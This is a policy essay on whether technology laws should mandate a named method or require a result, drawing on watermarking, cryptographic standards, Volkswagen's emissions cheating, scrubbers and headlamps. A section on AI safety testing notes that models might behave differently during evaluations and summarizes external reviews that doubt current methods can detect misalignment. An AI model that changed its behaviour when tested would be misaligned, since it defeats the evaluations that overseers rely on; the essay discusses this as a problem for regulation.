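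A 2024 California bill, AB 3211, would have required marks in AI-generated content and labels on social media. PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported the bill after first opposing it as "unworkable". All three belong to the coalition behind the C2PA metadata specification. A company that has already built its systems around C2PA stands to gain if its rivals must do the same, so their support calls for some of the same caution as Macrovision's.

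The bill failed, but its author and its sponsor, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, returned the next year with AB 853. The California State Assembly described that bill as a step toward "a regime in which all content can be verified". Its rule for cameras and phones is intended to start what the California Senate Judiciary Committee called a "paper trail of authenticity". Such a trail depends on wide adoption even more than AI labels do, because a missing signature is little reason for suspicion when only one camera in ten signs its pictures, but a good reason when nearly all do.

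Becker makes the coordination argument most directly, but he has also conceded the main objection to it. His statement on SB 1000 acknowledged that the 2024 act no longer accurately described the leading technologies for embedding provenance, so the act was out of date before it took effect. His remedy was to refer to specifications from standards bodies, which can change without another bill. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, published by Becker's office, adds that he has worked with officials who helped develop Europe's code of practice to make standards interoperable across borders.

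Child-safety groups also want binding rules, but there is less evidence that they want a particular filter. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* shows more than two dozen organizations backing a California bill on companion chatbots. The bill addressed what the chatbots could do to children and let companies choose the safeguards. It makes little difference to these groups whether chatbots use the same classifier, as long as they all protect children.

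### Is a minimum harmless?

Supporters of a named method have a good answer to the fear of lock-in, because an additive requirement sets only a minimum. Everyone gets the protection that exists today, and anyone with a better method can add it. In 2002, Eisner described the proposed standards as "baseline" technologies that would help devices reject pirated copies, while each studio kept using whatever protection system it liked. Macrovision and CGMS-A did operate side by side on the same analog outputs.

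One reply is that even a minimum requirement costs money, which is hardest on small companies. A large platform can spread the cost of a required filter over a billion users, but a new one can't. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told the Copyright Office that compulsory technical measures would be a barrier to newcomers.

The required method may also interfere with a better one, as two watermarks in the same picture can. Classifiers don't interfere in that way, but their mistakes add up. If the required classifier and a newer one each block 1 percent of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, a company that runs both will block about 2 percent. Customers will notice, and the company can't drop the required one to fix the problem.

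The most serious worry is that companies will do only the minimum the law requires. In 2022 the film studios' trade association, which wanted the government to designate measures, still warned that blanket requirements could end up "lowering rather than raising the bar" for services that had voluntarily adopted something better. Amazon pointed out that many services already did more than section 512 required. That is only mildly reassuring, because section 512(i) had never required any technique, so services had no required technique to treat as sufficient.

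How much this matters depends on what companies would do without the law. Suppose the required classifier, A, costs 4 and stops 40 of every 100 dangerous requests, while a better one, B, costs 6 and stops 60. Each company will spend at most 8 on filtering, so it can't run both. A company that would have had no filter now stops 40 more requests, but one that would have used B now stops 20 fewer. If the companies are the same size, the law stops more requests overall as long as fewer than two-thirds of them would have chosen B and the rest would have had no filter. With a budget of 10, each company could run both classifiers and stop 76, assuming that whether one misses a request is independent of whether the other does.

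A required minimum is therefore safest when it is cheap. Adding a few lines of metadata costs so little that hardly any developer would drop a watermark to pay for it. A classifier has to check every request, so its cost grows with use, and a company that must pay for a required classifier is more likely to drop its own.

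## The case for requiring a result and keeping the list of methods open

If the law accepted either of two classifiers, a company that could afford only one could choose the better one. Supporters of a middle view therefore want the legislature to state the aim and let a regulator or standards body, which can act faster, decide which methods meet it. Nobody had that power over the 1998 recorder rule. The regulator or standards body could approve a new watermark once tests showed that it worked, and drop an old one once someone had broken it, without waiting for the legislature to vote.

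Shapiro objects that requiring a result only hands the hard decisions to an agency. That is true, but an agency can employ engineers and reconsider its decisions every year, and a legislature rarely does either. The approach has had quite different results in three American cases and one British one.

### Digital audio recorders

Digital audio tape recorders went on sale in Japan and Europe in 1987. They could copy a recording without losing quality, and then copy the copy, so American record companies threatened to sue anyone who sold them in the United States. The companies first asked Congress to require a specific method, in which they would remove a narrow band of frequencies from their music and recorders would not record anything in which that band was silent. The National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, tested the system in 1988 and found that it audibly damaged some music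 and was easy to bypass, and Congress did not adopt it.

The record companies and the manufacturers then agreed on the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS), which permits any number of digital copies of an original, such as a CD, but no digital copies of those copies. Two bits accompany the digital sound. One indicates whether the music is under copyright, and the other whether the source is an original. A recorder that receives copyrighted music from an original makes the copy and changes the second bit. If someone then tries to copy that copy, the next recorder reads the changed bit and will not record.

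The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 gave manufacturers of digital audio recorders three ways to comply. They could use the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS), a system with the same functional characteristics that exchanged copyright and copying information accurately with SCMS machines, or any other system that the Secretary of Commerce had certified as preventing unauthorized serial copying. The second option is narrow, since a system that must exchange data with SCMS machines has to resemble SCMS, but the third leaves room for quite different designs. An earlier version of the bill, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1992), defined SCMS to include any system that the Secretary set out in an order.

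Manufacturers seem to have used neither alternative to SCMS, which went into digital tape, MiniDisc and consumer CD recorders. There is no obvious record of the Secretary certifying another system. This doesn't show that the clauses failed, because manufacturers had little reason to develop a better way to restrict copying when it would not have helped them sell recorders.

The act became outdated because of how it defined a recorder. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not a digital audio recording device, because it copied files from a computer's hard drive and the act did not cover computers. People were already starting to copy music with computers, and the Secretary's power to approve new systems had no effect on computers. The act's royalties on recorders and blank media peaked at $5.2 million in 2000 and fell to about $2.4 million by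 2005. An AI law with an open list of methods could still become outdated if it defines what it covers too narrowly. California's marking duty, for instance, covers images, video and audio but not text.

### The broadcast flag

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, kept a list of approved technologies for the broadcast flag. Its rule of November 2003 covered digital television receivers built from July 2005 onward. If a receiver detected the flag in a program, it could record the program or send it out in digital form only with a technology on the list.

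In August 2004, nine months after adopting the rule, the commission approved thirteen technologies from companies including Sony, Microsoft and TiVo. The film studios and the National Football League had opposed TiVo's technology, which would let subscribers send recordings over the internet to a small group of registered devices. The studios had campaigned for the flag, so the decision is some evidence that a regulator can keep a list without simply serving the industry that asked for the rule.

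The list did have a drawback that the audio act's equivalence clause avoided. A manufacturer with a system equivalent to SCMS could start selling it and defend it later if someone objected, but a company with a new way to record flagged programs would have needed the commission's permission before its first sale. The rule therefore excluded any technology the commission had not yet approved, which is hardest on a start-up with little money and no lawyers in Washington.

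In May 2005, two months before manufacturers had to comply, a federal appeals court struck the rule down in *American Library Association v. FCC*. It held that Congress had given the commission authority over equipment only while it was receiving a broadcast, but the flag controlled what the equipment did with the program afterwards. The court did not need to consider how well the thirteen technologies worked. The commission formally deleted the rule in 2011.

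An AI regulator would take a similar risk if it relied on a general power to protect consumers to issue a list of approved watermarks. The risk has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A legislature that wants an approved list should create it expressly and say who maintains it. California did neither when it referred to "widely adopted" specifications.

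### From DES to AES

Federal encryption standards have been changing for almost fifty years. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 scrambled data with a secret 56-bit key. There are about 72 quadrillion such keys, and anyone able to try them all could read the data. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned the same year that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day.

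The Data Encryption Standard (DES) required a review every five years. According to NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999), officials reaffirmed it in 1983, 1987 and 1993. By 1993 they knew of concerns that the key was too short, but they believed it was long enough for the standard's expected life. They also noted that users could get more security by applying DES three times with different keys. Route Fifty's *NIST wants to phase out DES* (2004) gives the expected life as 15 years, which DES had already exceeded by the 1993 review.

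In July 1998 the digital-rights group EFF demonstrated a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. Trying every key at that rate would take about nine days. The machine found the correct key in 56 hours.

NIST moved faster after that. In November 1999 it announced that it could no longer support ordinary DES for many applications. From March 2000 agencies could use ordinary DES only in older systems, and Triple DES, which applies DES three times, became the preferred algorithm. The revised standard also let agencies use any other approved algorithm instead.

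Meanwhile, NIST was running a public competition for a successor to DES. Fifteen designs entered, and cryptographers around the world spent about two years trying to break them. The winning design, by two Belgian researchers, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. NIST withdrew DES on May 19, 2005.

DES kept its approval until 2005, 28 years after the first warning, almost seven years after EFF's demonstration and three and a half years after AES was ready. These figures overstate how long agencies were legally bound to DES, however, because NIST told them in 1997 that they could use Triple DES if they needed more security.

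By then the resistance came from users. The Federal Register's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3* (2005) summarizes fifteen comments on the plan. Three opposed the withdrawal, citing large investments in DES, and five accepted that DES was inadequate but raised problems with the transition. NIST withdrew the standard anyway but left the specification online for private companies that still wanted it. Triple DES, which NIST had intended as a bridge to AES, remained approved until the end of 2023.

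### The move to post-quantum methods

The replacement now under way is larger. Most secure internet connections use RSA or elliptic-curve methods to agree on a secret key and check digital signatures. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break both. In 2016, NIST opened a competition for methods that would resist such a computer, and it approved the first three in August 2024. Attackers again eliminated some weak candidates before they reached the list. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, which had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on a single processor core.

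An executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires the most important federal systems outside national security to use post-quantum methods for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The order leaves the choice of algorithm to NIST's approved standards, and several of its definitions cite a NIST document "or any successor policy", so the order can follow NIST's list as it changes.

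On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their transition to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

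Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner.

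| | DES | RSA and elliptic-curve methods |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning | 1977 | 1994 |
| Public demonstration of a practical break | July 1998 | None announced at the key lengths now recommended |
| Approved alternative | Triple DES from 1997 as an option, AES from November 2001 | August 2024 |
| Federal deadline or withdrawal | May 2005 | End of 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures, on the most important systems |
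| AI companies' own target | Not applicable | First half of 2027 for Anthropic and OpenAI |

This response was possible because approved replacements were ready. If NIST had waited for a practical break before starting its competition, officials in December 2026 would have had no replacement to direct people to. An agency that keeps a list therefore needs to look for replacements while the current method still seems sound.

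The new post-quantum standards may eventually need replacing too. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic had published results that week which weaken the mathematics behind the two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These results were separate from the findings in the joint statement. Anthropic knew of no practical break, but was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. The case for moving to them still holds, since the methods they replace are in more danger.

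Updating a list of methods quickly helps little if equipment can't adopt the new ones. The NSA warned that some devices check their own software with algorithms that are difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and it advised buyers to insist on spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. AI marking could have the same problem. A company can replace a watermark detector on its servers in a day, but a signing chip in a camera may stay in use for ten years. A regulator that wants to keep its list open may therefore have to require devices that can accept new methods.

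### When a bad method gets onto the list

Approval can make a bad method seem credible. In 2006 NIST approved four random-number generators for use in cryptography, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. Software uses the output of such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict that output may be able to reconstruct the keys.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is not feasible. In each round the generator multiplies Q by a secret number *t*, takes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest. It then gets its next secret from the horizontal coordinate of *t*P.

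Now suppose someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. From one block of output, they can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits and so recover the point *t*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives

*d*(*t*Q) = *t*(*d*Q) = *t*P,

and the coordinate of *t*P is the generator's next secret. They can predict everything the generator produces from then on. Nobody could find *d* from P and Q alone, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first. The NSA supplied the points and did not show how it had chosen them.

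Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility publicly in August 2007, but NIST kept the generator on the list. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden suggesting that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, but it didn't remove it until June 2015, nearly eight years after the researchers' warning. NIST took less time to withdraw DES after EFF built its machine.

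NIST's reliance on the NSA's expertise shows how an agency that keeps a list of approved methods can come to depend on an interested party. The NSA's job included breaking codes as well as protecting them. In 2014, an outside committee told NIST to build up its own staff so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently. An AI regulator that borrowed its experts from the leading developers would have much the same weakness.

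Having several approved methods did limit the damage. Anyone who took the 2007 warning seriously could switch to one of the other three generators and still comply, which a law naming Dual_EC_DRBG would have prevented. But many users never choose a generator. The security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used toolkit, and Reuters later reported that RSA had a $10 million contract with the NSA. Outsiders could at least find the flaw because NIST published the design. They could not have done the same with VEIL, because its specification was secret.

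### Britain's accredited technology

The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in October 2023, comes closest to an approved list for safety filters. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a service to use "accredited technology" to find terrorist content that users post publicly, or child sexual abuse material in public or private messages. It can also order the service to use its best efforts to develop or obtain technology to find the abuse material. Ofcom must first get a report from an independent expert and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate.

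A technology qualifies only if Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits it as meeting minimum standards of accuracy, which the Secretary of State must approve and publish. Ofcom began consulting on the standards in December 2024. At the end of 2025, more than two years after the act passed, the government had not published any standards and Ofcom had not accredited any technology, so Ofcom could not yet order a service to use one.

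The delay is partly because the standard is hard to set. If a service carries a billion images a day and one in a million is illegal, it carries 1,000 illegal images a day. A detector that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 990 illegal images and about a million innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. On a small forum where one image in a hundred is illegal, about nine in ten of the same detector's flags would be correct. No one can therefore judge from a single accuracy figure whether a technology is good enough for every service.

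With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a private message, so any scanning would have to happen on a user's phone. Security researchers and messaging companies argued that this would create a weakness that criminals could exploit. A minister told the House of Lords in September 2023 that Ofcom could issue an order only where technically feasible and where an accredited technology existed.

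The effect of an empty list depends on the rest of the law. Section 512(i) gave American copyright owners no standard, but British services still have general duties to deal with illegal content. Ofcom's codes for those duties recommend that certain services compare uploads with a database of known abuse images, though a service may use another approach if it can show that it meets the duty. These more flexible rules have started working sooner than the formal list, much as the EU's code of practice has given companies voluntary guidance.

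### How Volkswagen passed the test

A law that leaves the method open also relies heavily on its test of the result. American law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit per mile and leaves the engine design to the manufacturer. The regulator measured emissions in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their emission controls fully only during the test.

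Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Their 2014 results led to further investigation, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating, saying that some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

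This is a serious problem for result-based requirements, but naming a method would not have solved it. The cars already had equipment to reduce nitrogen oxide, and software made it less effective outside the laboratory. A company required to install a named safety classifier could likewise relax its threshold after an inspection. The European Union responded by adding road tests in 2017, so manufacturers could no longer rely on a single predictable laboratory cycle.

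### Whether AI safety has such tests

A regulator could design a reasonable test for watermarks. It could take 10,000 marked pictures, crop and compress them, and count how many the detector still recognizes, then run the detector on 10,000 unmarked photographs to measure false positives. It could change the edits each year and keep them secret until the test began, to stop companies from preparing only for the test. Someone might still invent an attack the regulator had not tried, but both error rates have a clear meaning.

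Safety classifiers are harder to test because people who want a dangerous answer keep changing how they ask. A regulator can count how many known attacks a classifier stops and how many harmless questions it blocks, but it can't sample attacks that nobody has invented yet. But a successful attack is usually easy to confirm, as it often is in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could confirm the attack by running the code and checking whether it recovered keys from a weaker version of HAWK. Confirming that an answer is dangerous also takes someone who knows whether the instructions would work, but a regulator with the right experts could manage that.

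Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, has no comparable test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at those tests. An AI model might also learn to behave differently during a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognized the laboratory.

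In October 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined Anthropic's evidence for concluding that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

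That last finding matters most for a result-based law. If a model would probably pass a test whether its risk was low or high, passing is weak evidence of safety. A statute could require companies to keep the risk of catastrophe below a stated level by any method they liked, but a regulator relying on this kind of evidence could not tell who was complying. The problem would get worse as models became more capable, because the reassurance came mainly from their limited ability.

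Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as fairly lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from speeding up AI research, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company can reasonably take extra precautions based on such a finding, but a court would need a firmer answer if a fine depended on the threshold.

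Outside evaluation is becoming more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop while the evidence depends on judgments that outsiders can't examine. Even before anyone has a reliable test, a legislature could require developers to give evaluators the kind of access METR had in November and to let them publish without a veto. The regulator could set a pass mark later, if evaluators showed that their methods could distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

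## Whether required methods have kept out better ones

A list that a regulator can revise is worth setting up only if rules without one shut out better methods. Video recorders are weak evidence of this, because no better protection for analog tape seems to have appeared. Sulfur scrubbers and car headlamps are more useful cases, because in both fields the rule lasted more than a decade and manufacturers had other methods to offer.

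### How a percentage became a scrubber

Coal-fired power plants give off sulfur dioxide, a major cause of acid rain. A scrubber brings the exhaust gas into contact with a chemical, usually wet limestone, that captures the sulfur dioxide. A plant can also burn lower-sulfur coal, or remove some of the sulfur from its coal before burning it, though commercial cleaning removes less than 30 percent.

A federal rule of 1971 let new plants use any of these methods, as long as they emitted no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu of heat. In 1977 Congress also told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require a percentage reduction in emissions, however clean the coal was. Most new plants had to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, and those with very low emissions had to remove 70 percent. The rule specified a result, but in practice a plant needed a scrubber to achieve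 it. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) explains that Congress wanted to protect miners in states with high-sulfur coal, who stood to lose their jobs if power companies switched to cleaner coal.

The rule let a plant use other methods in addition to scrubbing, such as burning low-sulfur coal. EPA could adjust the numbers, but only Congress could drop the percentage requirement, and it did so in 1990, 13 years later. The new law capped total emissions and required plants to hold a permit for each ton they emitted. A plant could use any method to cut emissions, and if it removed more sulfur than it had to, it could sell its spare permits. Trading started in 1995 with about 260 of the dirtiest generating units. Scrubbers accounted for 45 percent of that year's reductions, and the rest came from fuel changes, including switches to low-sulfur coal.

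Most low-sulfur coal came from remote parts of the West, and by the late 1980s railroad deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship than it was in 1977. A new plant that burned it still had to pay for a scrubber under the 1977 rule. This is fair evidence of legal lock-in, although Congress had at first disfavored low-sulfur coal on purpose.

### What engineers invented

Popp examined whether the 1990 law also changed what engineers worked on. The study combines US patents on sulfur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997 with a federal survey of power plants, which records how much sulfur each scrubber removed and what it cost to run. Popp excluded some scrubbers, such as those that removed half the sulfur or less, which left 180.

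For each scrubber, Popp estimated the stock of patented knowledge available when the plant installed it. A new patent counts for little at first because few engineers know about it, and an old one counts for less as better ideas replace it. In the main version of the model, a patent's weight *s* years after it was granted is

e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s* + 1))).

The weight starts at 0.22, peaks at 0.48 after four years and then declines. Popp estimated how the stock of knowledge affected removal rates and running costs, allowing for factors such as coal prices and the scrubber's design.

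| Estimated effect, four years after the patent | Patents before 1990 | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| One patent's effect on the removal rate | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Effect of one year's patents on the removal rate | 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |
| Yearly running costs saved at each scrubber, per patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |

One patent saved very little of the $3.05 million a year that the average scrubber cost to run. But inventors obtained about 71 patents a year in the 1980s, and on these estimates a year's patents would have cut running costs by nearly a tenth. The same patents had no detectable effect on how much sulfur a scrubber removed.

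The scrubbers that plants installed show much the same pattern. Of the 41 in the sample that fell under the 1977 rule, 18 removed exactly 90 percent and only 7 removed more. Of the 26 in the 1990s group, 22 removed more than 90 percent.

Popp tested whether engineers had found ways to remove more sulfur before 1990 that power companies had no reason to use. He assumed that patents took effect much more slowly, with a peak after 17 years, so that inventions from the late 1970s would count most in the mid-1990s. Those inventions still had almost no effect on removal rates.

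### Did regulation stimulate invention or misdirect it?

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, give the rules more credit. London power stations had used scrubbers since 1926, and the US government had paid for research since 1955, but until the late 1960s inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year. After Congress ordered national air standards in 1970, the annual number never fell below 76. American scrubber suppliers increased from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

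Experience also helped lower costs. Each time the total power generated with wet limestone scrubbers doubled, running costs fell to about 83 percent of their previous level. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved over twenty years. Most of the improvement in cost and performance came before 1990.

Taylor and colleagues also compared the timing of patents with new laws and with public research spending. Laws, including one failed attempt to pass a law, explained 39 percent of the variation in patents, and spending explained 4 percent. The first figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had to choose the years in which each law should have had an effect. But Hounshell and other colleagues found a similar pattern for nitrogen oxides, where innovation in Japan, Germany and the United States followed strict regulation.

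The two studies are compatible on the main point. The rules created customers for scrubbers, which gave engineers a reason to invent. Those customers needed to remove 90 percent of the sulfur, so most of the useful work went into doing that more cheaply. Popp estimates that a typical patent saved the industry about $6 million in total, about four times the roughly $1.5 million spent on research per patent.

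Taylor and colleagues report that the best scrubbers could remove 95 percent by 1989, but Popp finds that the earlier patents did not improve removal. Popp's model attributes differences between regulatory periods to the rules themselves, so it may miss improvements that arrived with a new rule. Operators also learned a good deal that they never patented.

The studies disagree more about permit trading. Popp concludes that it led to inventions that were better for the environment. Taylor and colleagues see no sign that it encouraged innovation better, though they acknowledge that its supporters could argue scrubbers were already mature by 1990. A simpler explanation for the high removal rates of the 1990s is that plants needing only modest cuts could now switch to lower-sulfur coal, so those still buying scrubbers probably wanted large cuts.

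Much of the trouble came from the fixed target. If the law had accepted any technique that removed 90 percent, power companies would still have had no reason to pay for 95. A result-based requirement can also hold back improvement, unless regulators raise the target or companies gain something by beating it. The scrubber record also supports the worry that companies will do no more than the law requires.

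Coal cleaning offers better evidence of research lock-in. Patents on it grew rapidly in the early 1970s, when a new plant could comply by burning cleaned coal. They fell steeply after the 1979 rule that carried out Congress's instruction, while patents in the field as a whole declined gradually. They did not recover after 1990, even though the new law let plants use cleaned coal again. Public money for coal cleaning continued after 1979, so it was mainly private inventors who lost interest. It is unclear whether this was a real loss, because coal cleaning had never removed much sulfur and cheap low-sulfur coal had taken over part of its market by 1990.

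Expecting a law can also misdirect research. During the 1980s Congress repeatedly considered bills to control acid rain, and inventors worked on cheaper dry scrubbers that they expected older plants would have to install. The 1990 law let those plants switch to lower-sulfur coal instead, and the expected market disappeared.

### The sealed-beam headlamp

The American headlamp rule did more to keep out a rival technology. Early headlamps had separate bulbs, and changing one let in moisture and dirt, which shortened the new bulb's life. The sealed beam solved this because drivers replaced the whole unit instead of opening it, according to The Autopian's *All Cars in the U.S. Used to Have Round Sealed Beam Headlights*. A *Road & Track* feature on Magzter dates the carmakers' agreement on a round, seven-inch version to 1940. As with Macrovision, the industry had settled on a method before there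 was a federal rule.

Car rules were a mixture of state laws and industry norms until 1968, when the first federal safety standards took effect. According to Citroënvie's *The Sealed-beam Headlight and North American Citroëns*, the federal lighting standard at first copied what had become normal. Uniform lamps were easy for drivers to replace when they broke. An engineering paper, *Interchangeability of Automotive Headlamps*, concluded that standard designs served the public under certain conditions and warned against adding new designs that brought no benefit.

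NHTSA, the vehicle-safety regulator, could change the standard without a vote in Congress, and did so several times. It allowed rectangular lamps in 1975, and *Halogen Sealed Beam Headlamps* (1979) reports that by the 1979 model year it had amended the standard in ways that allowed more efficient halogen lamps. Both changes kept the sealed unit. The 2005 bill on the analog hole would similarly have allowed better versions of VEIL but no rival watermark.

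The alternative to the sealed beam was the composite headlamp, which has a replaceable bulb and can be shaped to fit the car. European drivers had it in the 1950s, but NHTSA didn't allow it in the United States until June 1983, after Ford had lobbied for the change (Jalopnik, *Why Did Automakers Switch From Sealed Beam Headlights?*). The federal rule accounted for 15 years of that wait. The docket number for the change, 81-11, suggests that the formal process started in 1981 and that most of the delay came before it.

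NHTSA's chief counsel, Frank Berndt, wrote in a letter that the change was meant to give manufacturers more freedom in designing the front of a car so that they could improve its aerodynamics (Berndt, 1984, *FMVSS Interpretation*). Safety was not the main reason, and there is no good estimate of whether the composite lamp prevented crashes, though it was better for designers and for fuel economy. Carmakers adopted the lamp soon after they were allowed to, which is strong evidence that the law, rather than habit or equipment, had kept them using the sealed beam.

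### From one legal bulb to a list

At first, NHTSA only replaced one narrow rule with another. A car with replaceable bulbs had to have exactly two headlamps, each with one bulb of a standard type. A representative of the lamp maker Hella noted in a 1983 letter to Berndt that only one type of replaceable bulb was legal, and called it the "Ford bulb" because it had no official name.

Volkswagen asked to use four lamps. NHTSA refused, partly because it did not know whether they could produce too much light or badly aimed beams. General Motors then asked to put two bulbs in each of two lamps, which would allow a lower hood. A notice in the Federal Register (1985) records that NHTSA considered the two ideas together and accepted both in May 1985.

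Each new type of bulb still needed its own rule, with public notice and comment. NHTSA had added five types this way before it decided that the process took too long. In January 1993 it opened a public file in which a manufacturer could register the dimensions and electrical details of a new bulb. NHTSA dropped work on a rule for a sixth type and registered that bulb in the file instead. Under the procedure in a March 1995 notice (Federal Register (1995)), the agency had 30 days to accept or reject a submission.

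NHTSA had turned a rule that required a named method into something close to a list of approved methods. It could do this safely because the tests applied to the finished headlamp, so any lamp with a new bulb still had to light the road well enough without dazzling other drivers.

### Sixteen years for adaptive beams

There was no such test for the next big improvement, the adaptive beam. It uses a camera to find other vehicles, then dims only the part of the light that would dazzle their drivers, either by moving a shade in front of the lamp or by switching off individual LEDs. The rest of the road stays as bright as under high beams.

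European rules permitted adaptive beams in 2006. Toyota petitioned for them in the United States in March 2013, and NHTSA published its proposal in October 2018. The final rule took effect on February 22, 2022, about 16 years after Europe permitted the beams and nearly nine years after the petition.

A rule can evidently keep a method off the road even when nobody is certain that the rule forbids it. The US headlight standard provided for a lower beam and an upper beam and limited the light each could give, but an adaptive beam is neither. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022) says that manufacturers had held back mainly because they were unsure whether the standard allowed adaptive beams. NHTSA had not formally answered that question before 2018.

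The delay had other causes. Manufacturers waited seven years after the European approval before Toyota filed its petition. NHTSA also could not copy the European test, in which an engineer drives the car on public roads and judges whether the lights cause glare, because American law requires objective standards and manufacturers certify their own cars. SAE International, the engineering society, did not publish an objective test until June 2016, and NHTSA thought that the test needed real curves as well as a straight track.

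NHTSA had reason to be careful about glare, because it received more than 5,000 comments when it asked about headlamps in 2001. Even so, its pace is hard to defend. Volkswagen asked in 2016 for permission to sell a limited number of cars with adaptive beams, and BMW made a similar request the next year. Those sales might have produced useful evidence from American roads, but NHTSA left both requests pending until the day it issued the final rule, when it denied them. By then Congress had ordered it to allow adaptive beams within two years.

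Nobody has reliably estimated how many deaths the delay caused. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited in the final rule, found that 29 percent of US road deaths in 2014 happened in the dark on unlit roads. Many of those crashes also involved alcohol or tiredness, and better headlamps would have prevented only some of the rest. NHTSA decided it could not quantify the benefits.

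The 2022 rule permits adaptive beams but doesn't require them. It also sets tests that differ from SAE's, although manufacturers had warned that a separate American standard would require separate hardware. In December 2024 NHTSA denied petitions to reconsider the rule (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2024)).

### Compared with Macrovision

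| Rule | Additive or exclusive | Who could change it | How long the change took | What the rule held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers at new coal plants | Additive | Congress, with EPA adjusting the numbers | 13 years | Low-sulfur coal as a cheaper way to comply |
| Sealed-beam headlamps | Exclusive | NHTSA | 15 years under the federal rule | Headlamps with replaceable bulbs |
| Separate lower and upper beams | Exclusive in effect | NHTSA | About 16 years after Europe, nearly 9 after the petition | Adaptive beams |
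| Macrovision on analog recorders | Additive | Congress | Never changed | No better protection for tape that anyone has identified |

Rules that allowed only one method did the most to keep out competing ones. For example, carmakers wanted to use composite headlamps and adaptive beams, which they were already selling abroad. The scrubber rule let plants do more than it required but gave them little reason to. The Macrovision rule caused the least trouble, mostly because analog tape was dying out.

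These cases support an open list less strongly than its supporters might hope, because the legal power to revise a list is not enough if the regulator still has to work out how to judge what goes on it. NHTSA could change its headlamp rules without a vote in Congress, yet it took about as long as Congress took to drop the scrubber requirement. It dealt with new bulbs quickly only after it had a test that didn't depend on the bulb. The federal move from DES to AES also went faster once officials had an approved replacement.

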